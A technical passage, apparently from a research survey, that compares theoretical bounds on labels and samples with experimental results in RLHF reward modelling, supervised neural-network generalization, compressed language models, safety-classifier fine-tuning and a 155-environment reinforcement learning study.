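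If the number of parameters were the right dimension, larger models should have needed more labels, not fewer. Pretraining probably explains the difference, because a larger model starts with better features and has less to learn from the labels. The reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained only on Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5 percent of comparisons between summaries of news articles, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9 percent).

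Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report an exception in *Does RLHF Scale?*. On AlignBench, their test of general chat quality, language models trained against a reward model with 9 billion parameters did better than those trained against one with 32 billion. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model fits noise in the human labels. Their experiment compares only two sizes and measures them indirectly, through the language models trained against them, so it is weaker evidence about reward models than the direct tests of seven sizes by Stiennon and colleagues.

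### Label counts since 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. For each comparison, a person watched two one- or two-second clips and took 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function was available, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

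People need much longer to judge text. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and their training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) instead puts the size of this widely used OpenAI dataset at 92,000 comparisons.

For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training data, with a ranking of 4 to 9 answers for each. A ranking of 4 answers gives 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 gives 36, and there were about ten times as many pairs as prompts. The label count is therefore about 33,000 if each ranking counts as one label, or several hundred thousand if each pair does. Zhu and colleagues' n is the number of rankings, so it should be compared with the smaller figure. OpenAI held back another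 17,887 prompts for validation. The reinforcement learning step used 31,144 training prompts.

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies at every turn of a conversation, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two public datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each contain more than 40,000 training comparisons, according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

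Nine months of labelling for Skywork-Reward-V2 came to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 comparisons, the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's public data from 2022.

Counts for the leading commercial models are much harder to find. Lambert writes that cutting-edge research is often hidden within large technology companies. Lambert also says the data and computing for training a language model cost millions of dollars, but does not give a separate figure for human labels. As a rough guide, the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes would buy at most 500,000 labels at $1 each, or 50,000 at $10, and a laboratory may sign several such contracts.

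### AI labels as a substitute

The number of human labels also depends on how many an AI model can supply. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair in a dataset, then fitted a reward model to those labels. They sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. They kept the AI's label where the reward model agreed strongly, reversed it automatically where the reward model disagreed most strongly, and had people label pairs from the uncertain region in between. They then fitted a new reward model and repeated the process.

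On OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human labels. Language models trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on the fully human-labelled data. For 40,000 comparisons, that would be 2,400 to 2,800 human labels.

The linear bound does not account for an AI judge that can already roughly predict what people want. It counts the labels that match people's choices, whether they come from people or from the judge, so people can supply far fewer than n labels when the judge is good. Xu and colleagues assume that the judge has at least a coarse understanding of the task, and they check this with human feedback on less than 0.1 percent of the pairs. They warn that AI judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, the difficulty of the task and their own biases. The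 pairs that the judge gets wrong are often the ones that matter most for a specialised task.

The saving would be smaller if the judge made the same mistake consistently. The reward model would learn that mistake from the judge's labels and then agree with them, so the sorting would put those pairs among the trusted ones and people would never see them. The 6 to 7 percent comes from two datasets on which a general language model was already a reasonable judge, and a developer can't assume the same share for a new task.

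### Labels used and labels needed

Success with 65,000 comparisons is consistent with an upper bound of 37 million, but the formula behind the bound guarantees nothing useful at the smaller sample size. With a dimension of 4,096, a largest reward difference of 2 and Stiennon and colleagues' 64,832 comparisons, the formula guarantees an error of at most 2.4. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would need no labels and would be off by at most 2 on any pair.

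A lower bound could conflict with the amounts laboratories have used, but the one from Zhu and colleagues also has an unstated constant. If that constant is 1 and the coverage factor is 2, the smallest the theorem allows, reaching a loss of 0.1 on the hardest problem takes at least 1.6 million comparisons. If the constant is one fifth, it takes at least about 66,000, close to the number Stiennon and colleagues released. Their summarization task may also be much easier than the hardest problem.

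The number of labels a laboratory used is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number needed. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. On two Atari games, an agent trained on 3,300 of these labels performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, so the 5,500 human labels may have been more than those games needed. On another game, Qbert, 5,500 human labels were too few for the agent to get past the first level. On the robotics tasks, human labels were typically between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, so human inconsistency increased the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about two. The success of the synthetic labels also shows that the worst case in Wang and colleagues' lemma, where even perfectly reliable choices don't reveal the best policy, didn't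 arise in most of these tasks.

Laboratories also measure success differently from the theorems. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 61 percent corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.45 over the human summaries. This advantage doesn't measure how far the model falls short of the best possible summaries, which is what the theorems on policies bound.

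The robotics tasks allow a fairer comparison, because their true rewards are known and are quadratic functions of a robot's measured features. If a robot has 24 such features, a quadratic function of them has 324 coefficients besides the constant and is linear in those coefficients, as the theorem requires. If rewards differ by at most 2, the formula gives about 3 million comparisons for an error of 0.1 and about 119,000 for an error of 0.5. With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward, although these results come from a single run per task.

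The bound is therefore more than a hundred times too high even here, although the agents had the harder task of fitting a neural network without the information that the reward was quadratic. The bound is too high partly because the agents didn't need an accurate reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success. A learned reward close to the true one is enough for good behaviour when the data cover the right answers, but these agents behaved well without a guarantee that theirs was close.

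The linear bound is therefore close to useless for estimating how much feedback is needed. Defensible inputs give anything from 25,000 comparisons to several billion, and the unsettled value of C adds further uncertainty.

### What additional labels bought

The rate at which more labels help is easier to check against experiments. In the linear theorem, reward error falls as 1/√n. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 1.1 points with each doubling of the data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and Anthropic also found a roughly constant gain in accuracy per doubling.

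If the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy fell as 1/√n, the gain from each doubling of the data would be about 29 percent smaller than the one before, rather than constant. Over three doublings, though, gains of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.8 points are hard to distinguish from three gains of 1.1 points. Constant gains can't continue for long in any case, because people's disagreement about which answer is better limits the achievable accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already approaching the accuracy of a single human when trained on all the data.

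Under either pattern, further accuracy soon becomes expensive. At a dollar a label, doubling a set of 65,000 comparisons costs $65,000 and raises accuracy by about one percentage point. The next doubling costs $130,000 for at most the same gain.

The rate also varies between datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, and found that the effect of size on accuracy depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, a more general test of reward models, extra data sometimes lowered the score. A developer who measured the rate on one dataset could therefore badly misjudge it for another.

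Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning step. Performance on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept increasing. Sampling more answers per prompt also helped mainly at first, with the largest improvement between one answer and four. Neither experiment added human labels, so the plateau does not measure the effect of more preference data, although *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites the work as evidence that more of it brings little.

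*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found an even stronger effect of the same kind. Raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent noticeably lowered performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of high-quality prompts. This result is a reason to choose prompts carefully, but it doesn't show that human comparisons stop being useful.

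Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model's own training data, using 11,000 mathematics questions with between 5 and 40 solutions each. The model's ability to pick out good solutions to new questions improved almost linearly as they went from an eighth of the questions to all of them. For a training set of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. This supports counting prompts instead of pairs when comparing a dataset with a theorem's n. But the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the experiment can't show how quickly a model learns from noisier human preferences.

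The benefit also depends on the size of the model being trained. Hou and colleagues found that RLHF with a 32-billion-parameter reward model improved average performance on reasoning tests by 4.4 percent for a 9-billion-parameter language model but by only 1.9 percent for a 200-billion-parameter one. A rate measured on a small model may therefore overstate how much the same labels would improve a larger one.

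Asghari and colleagues' baseline comes closest to measuring how more labels affect the final model. Its win rate was still rising at 200,000 comparisons collected offline, although the labels came from a reward model trained on human feedback rather than from people.

These results agree with the theorems that each further improvement takes more labels than the last. They don't confirm that halving the error takes four times as many labels, because accuracy and win rate are not reward error. A developer who needs to know the rate of improvement can train on increasing fractions of the labels already collected, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and extrapolate the curve to about twice as many labels. This doesn't require values for C or γ, but it does require a first batch of labels from the same task.

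## When bounds in supervised learning were tight, loose or beside the point

Bounds on learning from human preferences are recent, and few researchers have compared them with experiments. In supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer, researchers have compared bounds with the performance of trained neural networks since around 1990. The results range from close agreement to bounds too loose to use.

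A bound is tight if it is within a small factor, such as two or three, of what actually happens. It is loose if its value is far off, though error may still fall with more examples at roughly the rate the bound implies. It is irrelevant if it leaves out the variable that decides the outcome. A developer can sometimes use a loose bound by measuring once how far off it is and rescaling it. Rescaling doesn't help with an irrelevant bound, because the size of the correction depends on the missing variable.

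### Counting failures on fresh cases

The most dependable bound applies to a model that has finished training. A developer runs the model on n new cases, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will meet in use, and counts the failures. Suppose there are none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The boundary is

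p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below 0.1 percent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of only 7 percent for 300 clean tests, because it doesn't use the fact that results vary less when failures are rare. Halving the failure rate that a developer can certify takes twice as many tests with the 3/n rule and four times as many with Hoeffding's inequality.

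No one can improve on this rule with the same evidence, since a model with a failure rate of 3/n really does pass n tests one time in twenty. When some tests fail, a more general formula applies. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give it as

q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

where q is the observed error rate and the bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. Setting q to zero gives the 3/n rule again.

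This formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it learned, but the developer must choose the model before looking at the test results. Someone who tests 20 versions and keeps one that passed every test has to divide δ by 20, which raises the limit from 3/n to 6/n. The new cases must also resemble those the model will be used on later, and some failures are too rare to show up in a test of any practical size.

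### Binary and real inputs

A bound that holds before training has to cover every rule the learner might end up with. When there are infinitely many, theorists often measure the class of possible rules by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points don't lie in a row. No four points can be divided in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of lines in a plane is 3. For rules that compare a weighted sum of k inputs with a threshold, it is k + 1. If a learner picks a rule from a class with VC dimension D and gets all m training examples right, then with high confidence its error on new cases is at most on the order of D/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

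Cohn and Tesauro (1990), in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, tested how close real networks come to this worst case. Their simplest networks had 50 inputs and no hidden units, so each had a VC dimension of 51. Some learned a majority vote over inputs of 0 or 1. Others learned the same task with real-valued inputs between 0 and 1, classifying them by whether their sum exceeded 25. Cohn and Tesauro used training sets of 40 to 500 examples, in steps of 20, and trained 20 networks at each size. They discarded the runs that never fit all their training examples, 3.8 percent of those with binary inputs and 7.7 percent of those with real-valued inputs, and measured the error of the rest on 2,048 new examples.

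With real-valued inputs, the error followed the 1/m law (r² of 0.996, against 0.943 for an exponential curve) and was within a small constant of a bound by David Haussler and colleagues. With binary inputs, the VC dimension was the same, but the error fell exponentially, far faster than the bound implies.

To check these fits, Cohn and Tesauro generated artificial data from each fitted curve by adding noise like that in their measurements. For the binary task, only 6 percent of the datasets generated from the 1/m curve fitted that curve worse than the real data did, which is good evidence against it. For the real-valued task, the figure for the exponential curve was 14 percent. This is weaker evidence against the exponential, so the case for the 1/m law there depends more on its higher r².

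A harder pair of tasks gave a similar contrast. The networks had 26 inputs and three hidden units, and the last input reversed the answer when it was 1. With real-valued inputs the error again fell as 1/m. With binary inputs an exponential curve had the higher r², but the check with artificial data was inconclusive, and part of the decline seemed slower than exponential.

Cohn and Tesauro's results agreed with Haussler's bound, but that bound applies to Bayes-optimal learners, and they didn't know whether their training method was Bayes-optimal. A more general bound, by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, was too high to fit on Cohn and Tesauro's graph for the harder tasks.

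The reason for the exponential decline is also unsettled. Some theorists had predicted it for problems with a gap, where every available rule is either exactly right or clearly worse. A learner then reaches zero error once it has eliminated the worse rules. But *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992), the journal version of the study, found no evidence of such a gap. A developer who knew only the VC dimension could not have predicted which of the two curves a network would follow.

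For a very simple learner, we can calculate how loose the general bound is. In *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism*, Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues (1995) studied rules that divide the plane with a line through the origin, using data spread evenly in all directions. These rules have a VC dimension of 2. Among the rules that fit all m examples, the worst has an expected error of exactly 1.5/(m + 1). After 100 examples, this error is 1.5 percent, while the standard VC bound is about 37 percent. After 24 examples, the error is 6 percent and the bound is vacuous.

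Both numbers fall roughly as 1/m, so this bound is loose as defined above. Kowalczyk and colleagues made it much tighter by also using how often the rules make each number of mistakes on a random sample. These frequencies depend on the input distribution, which the VC dimension ignores. The researchers could calculate them because they had chosen the distribution.

### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, turned VC theory into advice for people training neural networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they suggested that the number of examples should be about the number of weights divided by the acceptable error. For 90 percent accuracy, this means ten examples per weight. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, which seemed to work fairly well in practice.

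The theorem itself asks for far more. For a network of N threshold units that gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples right, it requires

m ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε)

A network with 50 inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 521 weights, including thresholds. For an error of 10 percent, the rule of thumb gives 5,210 examples and the theorem gives 1.36 million. Baum and Haussler also prove that with fewer than 156 examples, any learning method has at least a 1 percent chance of exceeding 10 percent error on some distribution. The theorem's upper bound is nearly 9,000 times this lower bound.

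Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" and expected the true constants to be closer to 1. The theory gave the form W/ε, but developers got a usable number from experience with networks of the time. People could correct this loose bound by measurement, as long as they kept training the same sort of network.

Later networks broke the rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. It got 89 percent of new images right. At that error rate, the rule asks for about 15 million images, or 300 times as many as there were. (The theorem covers only two classes, so the comparison is rough.)

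Zhang and colleagues then retrained the same network with random labels in place of the real ones. It still learned every training label, but its accuracy on new images fell to chance, 10 percent. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95 percent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

These results rule out explaining the gap between training and test error with any bound that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of images. Such a bound has the same value for true labels as for random ones. The gap with random labels is 90 points, so the bound must be at least 90 points and can't explain a gap of 11 points with true labels. This applies to bounds based on VC dimension and to those based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of rules can fit random labels.

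Techniques for discouraging overfitting may help keep the trained network simple, but they don't fully explain why it generalizes. Without the two techniques that Zhang and colleagues varied, the network still classified 86 percent of new images correctly, and some networks fitted random labels even with such techniques switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes from these experiments that the learning algorithm has no simple class of models but still generalizes well.

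### Bounds that use the trained network

PAC-Bayes bounds escape this argument because they depend on what the network learned. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a standard term for bounds with an ε and a δ, with Bayes. Before seeing the data, the theorist fixes a distribution P over networks. After training, the theorist chooses a second distribution Q, concentrated on networks that do well. The bound then has the same form as the one for test cases, with ln(1/δ)/n replaced by

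(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The KL divergence from P to Q measures how much training narrowed the choice of weights. It can be small even for a network with millions of weights if many settings near the trained weights work about as well.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to networks trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had 471,000 weights and a divergence of 5,144, or 0.094 per image. Its error on the training images was 2.8 percent, which gives a bound of 16.1 percent on its error on new images. The actual error on new images was about 3.4 percent. The best available upper limit on the same network's VC dimension was 26 million, so a VC bound would be vacuous with 55,000 images. When a network of this size learned random labels instead, the divergence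 rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous, as it should.

Across six architectures with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the bounds on error ranged from 16 to 22 percent. These bounds are loose, at about five times the measured error or more. They also apply to a network whose weights change at random each time it makes a prediction, which is slightly different from the network a developer would use. For the ordinary network, a bound computed from 10,000 test images was only half a percentage point above the measured error of 1 to 2 percent.

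For language models, researchers use a version based on file size. If C is the number of bits needed to store the trained model after compression, then for any loss between 0 and 1,

true error ≤ training error + √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

This is the earlier argument about many candidate rules. A file of C bits is one of 2^C possible files, so each extra bit raises the bound about as much as doubling the number of candidates would.

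*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first useful bounds of this kind for pretrained language models, treating each document as one example. Document-level bounds require such severe compression that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example instead. The resulting 1.2 trillion examples made it possible to obtain useful bounds for publicly available models compressed to about two bits per weight.

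For LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the bound guarantees that the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. The bound covers only contexts already in the dataset, with the next token drawn afresh. It doesn't cover new contexts, and a user's question is nearly always a new context.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that the certified quantity is meaningful anyway. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of it correlated at about 98 percent with accuracy on other tasks. The bound itself is a poorer guide. It is worse for the 70-billion-weight model (58.3 percent) than for the 7-billion-weight one, because the larger model's file size worsens the bound more than its better fit to the data improves it.

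Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, remove this penalty on size for models whose training data grow in proportion to their weights. Their inequality accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token, and the resulting bound improves as models grow. In their worked example, the gap between training and expected loss is at most 1.8 nats per token, when the training loss is about 2 and random guessing gives about 11. Measured gaps are extremely small, so the bound is far too high, although it moves in the right direction with scale. It applies to a compressed version of the model with slightly smoothed predictions, and again only in contexts from the training data.

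The most recent results come closer. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on problems whose answers a program can check. They transferred what it had learned to a second copy through a very small set of trainable numbers, then computed a bound for that copy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before training. The copy kept 84 to 97 percent of the first model's accuracy. The bound for an ordinary fine-tuned model of the same size was vacuous.

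These guarantees required between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems, which is practical when a program marks the answers. In mathematics, with 456,000 problems, the penalty for file size was 7 to 8 points. That penalty shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, so the same file trained on the 65,000 human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would have a penalty of about 20 points. Human labellers agree with each other on only about 73 percent of those comparisons, so a bound with that penalty could guarantee little more than chance accuracy, even for a good reward model.

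### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Developers now usually adjust a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch on labelled data. Lamb and colleagues adjusted five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, that classify chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. One of their methods trains as little as one number per layer. In an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers, storing those numbers at two bits each takes 64 bits, and a shared scale takes another 16.

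By the file-size formula, an 80-bit adjustment needs about 3,400 examples to bring the penalty down to 10 points. LoRA, the standard method for adjusting a model with little compute, produces a file of about 810,000 bits at its smallest setting for a 1-billion-weight model. That file needs 28 million examples for the same penalty, although its model is one-eighth the size of the one the 80-bit adjustment applies to. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper inequality, but they also find that the bound depends much more on the size of the adjustment than on the size of the model.

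The table shows their compact method on the 1-billion-weight model, with the version that has the lowest bound on each dataset.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error on new cases | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

All four bounds are within a factor of two of the measured error, so they count as tight. They certify the error rate of one fixed classifier on prompts and responses from the same source as the labelled ones, assuming the labels are correct. A new chatbot, or even a new system prompt, requires a new calculation. The bounds would also be invalid if the developers of the pretrained classifier had trained it on some of these public examples, because the starting model must be independent of the data.

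Judged by these results, the rule of ten examples per weight looks far too strict. It would require 80 billion examples for an 8-billion-weight model, and it is still too strict if we count only the weights that fine-tuning changes. On BeaverTails, LoRA trained about 2.8 million numbers for the 1-billion-weight model and reached an error of 14.6 percent. The rule would require 19 million examples for that error rate, but the dataset has 300,567. With the same labels, the compact method trained a tiny fraction as many numbers and had a higher error of 21.3 percent.

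The parameter-counting bound is irrelevant for this use because the outcome depends mostly on what the model already knew and how small a change the new task requires, and a count of weights measures neither. No single rescaling would fix the bound, since a model that can already recognise unsafe text would need a completely different correction from one that can't. Preference learning has the same problem, as Stiennon and colleagues' reward models showed.

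File-size bounds do account for the starting model, because their penalty depends only on what the developer changes. They also apply when the developer leaves the weights alone and searches for a better prompt. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the bound treats all such prompts alike, the penalty with 100 examples is 105 points, which makes the bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gets useful bounds from small datasets by using more informative priors. For instance, if a language model assigns each token of the chosen prompt enough probability that encoding it takes 3 nats instead of 11, the penalty drops to 56 points. That is still large, but the reduction comes from knowledge the developer already had and requires no extra labels.

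### What the tight cases had in common

In the tight cases, either the theorist knew a good deal about the problem or the learner had little left to choose. Cohn and Tesauro generated their own data from a rule that the network could represent exactly. A test-set bound applies to one fixed model, so it leaves the learner nothing to choose. Lamb and colleagues allowed so few adjustments that the learner could hardly overfit. Bounds were loose or vacuous when the learner could set millions of weights freely and the bound had to hold for any data.

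Bounds were also more useful when people could calculate everything in them. *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds* (Langford, 2002), a thesis on making bounds useful for real problems, assumes that examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, but a user can check every quantity in its bounds when applying them. A user can't do this with the preference bound from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, because it contains a constant with no stated value and a limit on the length of the true reward's weight vector.

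But most of these quantities become known too late to help set a budget. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the training error and the size of the finished file, so a developer can compute it only after paying for the labels and training the model. It could then show that the purchase was large enough or, if the file size stays about the same, suggest how much a second purchase would tighten the guarantee, but it can't guide a first purchase for a new task. The test-set bound is the exception, since a developer who wants to certify a failure rate below 1 percent knows before hiring anyone that this will take at least 300 test cases.

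Even after training, a bound computed from held-out test data is hard to beat. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. Lamb and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction. On their two smallest datasets, holding out about a tenth of the examples for testing was enough to match or beat the PAC-Bayes bound. For Egida, if a classifier gets 20 percent of the 79 held-out examples wrong, the test-set bound puts its true error below about 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the PAC-Bayes bound, which uses all 792 examples. On BeaverTails, the two bounds were within 3 percentage points of each other at every split. The PAC-Bayes bound is the better choice mainly when a developer can't spare even a tenth of the labels for testing.

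A test-set bound also works for a reward model. One comparison from each of the 17,887 prompts that OpenAI held back for InstructGPT is enough to measure a reward model's accuracy to within about 1 percentage point. But the guarantee covers only answers like those in the test set, and reinforcement learning may lead the language model to give different ones.

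## A test of reinforcement learning bounds on 155 environments

The comparisons in supervised learning each covered too few tasks to check whether a bound ranks tasks correctly by difficulty. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) ran a much larger test in reinforcement learning. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, they calculated five bounds for each of 155 environments and compared them with the number of steps two standard algorithms took to learn. The rewards are game scores and goals, so the samples are steps of play, not human labels.

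### The environments

Some bounds depend on quantities that are unknown for most games, such as the number of states. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program that tries every action in every reachable state and records the reward and the next state. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains the resulting tables for 67 environments from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (computer-generated game levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds, some with doors and keys). The number of states ranges from tens to tens of millions.

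All the environments are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The games are cut short to keep the tables manageable. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and a step in most of the Atari games is half a second. Freeway appears at eight lengths, and several other games appear more than once, so the environments aren't 155 independent tests.

The two algorithms, PPO and DQN, train neural networks, and developers also use PPO on language models. Sample complexity here means the number of steps an algorithm needs for a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments and DQN in 117.

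### The worst case

If an episode has T steps and each step offers A actions, there are A^T possible sequences of actions. Suppose only one of them earns a reward. A failed attempt rules out one sequence and gives no other information, so an agent has to try about half of them to have an even chance of success. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that exhaustive search solves any deterministic environment within

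T · ⌈A^T / 2⌉

steps, and that for any algorithm there is some environment where it can save at most one episode compared with this.

In Freeway, the player has three possible actions for guiding a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 steps of the game, the bound is 50 × 3⁵⁰ / 2, or about 10²⁵ steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps. The bound is therefore at least 10¹⁹ times too high for Freeway, although it is almost perfectly tight for the class of all deterministic environments.

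### Learning from random play

Freeway is much easier than the worst case because random play reveals which actions are good. An action's value under the random policy is the average total reward an agent gets by taking that action and then acting at random until the episode ends. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always picks the action with the highest such value plays optimally.

PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments (77 percent) but only 15 of the other 51 (29 percent). The property is less surprising in MiniGrid, where Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it always holds. MiniGrid gives a reward only for reaching a goal in time, so an action has positive value under random play exactly when the goal is still within reach. Without the 33 MiniGrid environments, the property holds in 71 of 122, or 58 percent.

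An environment can have this property and still be hard. For example, the property holds when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, but random play would almost never find that sequence. A useful measure of difficulty must therefore include how much random play an agent needs.

### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues build their measure from a simple algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. It has two settings: k, the number of actions to look ahead, and m, the number of episodes to run for each possibility. It chooses one action at a time:

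1. Start from the state reached by the actions chosen so far.
2. For every possible sequence of k actions, run m episodes that follow the sequence and then act at random to the end.
3. Average the rewards for each sequence, and find the sequence with the highest average.
4. Keep the first action of that sequence, then repeat the process for the next step.

There are T actions to choose, each choice takes A^k · m episodes, and each episode has T steps. The total is

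T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value of that exponent, k + log_A m, for which GORP has an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP's sample complexity is therefore T²A^H. This bound is exponential only in H, whereas the worst-case bound is exponential in T, the length of the episode.

If only one of the A^T action sequences earns a reward, H is about T and the bound does not improve. H is small and hardly grows with T when every correct action earns a point immediately. It is equally small if the points all come at the end of the episode, because the random episodes also run to the end.

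For the 50-step version of Freeway, H is at most 8.1, so GORP needs at most about 18 million steps, enough to look one action ahead with about 2,400 random episodes per action. This bound is at least 12 times the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed, but it is far closer to that number than 10²⁵ is.

A general formula gives an upper bound on H that depends on the gap in value between the best action and the next best. The number of episodes grows as 1/gap², just as the number of comparisons in Hoeffding's inequality grows as 1/ε². But the formula uses the worst state on any optimal path, so a single state with a tiny gap can make the bound very large even if GORP almost never reaches it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used the full tables to bound GORP's chance of failure state by state. In one small maze, a formula for environments with a goal gave a bound on H of 8.52, and the state-by-state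 method reduced it to 1.64. The corresponding number of steps fell from 116 million to about 61,000.

### Close in level or right in order

The other three bounds come from earlier theory. The UCB bound multiplies the number of states, S, by A and T, and applies to an algorithm that seeks out actions it hasn't tried. The covering length, L, is the number of episodes of random play needed for a 50% chance of trying every action in every state. The planning window, W, is the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards.

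Laidlaw and colleagues judged the bounds by rank correlation, which is 1 if a bound puts the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. They also calculated an error factor for each environment, which is how many times too high or too low the bound is. The table gives the results for PPO on the environments it solved.

| Predictor of PPO's steps | Rank correlation | Median error factor |
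|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T⌈A^T/2⌉ | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covering length, TL | 0.35 | 6.3 million |
| Planning window, T²A^W | 0.69 | 110,000 |
| UCB, SAT | 0.26 | 20 |
| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 | 31 |
| GORP's measured steps | 0.79 | 7.3 |
| DQN's measured steps | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The UCB bound has the smallest error factor of the five bounds but is nearly as bad as the worst-case bound at ranking environments. A small error factor is easier to get than it seems, because no successful run took more than five million steps. If the true step counts ranged from 5,000 to 5 million, a guess of 158,000 for every environment would never be wrong by more than a factor of 32, but it would not help tell easy environments from hard ones.

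The planning window, by contrast, ranks environments fairly well but is typically too far off to use as a budget. It could help someone judge which of two environments will take longer, but not whether a million steps will be enough.

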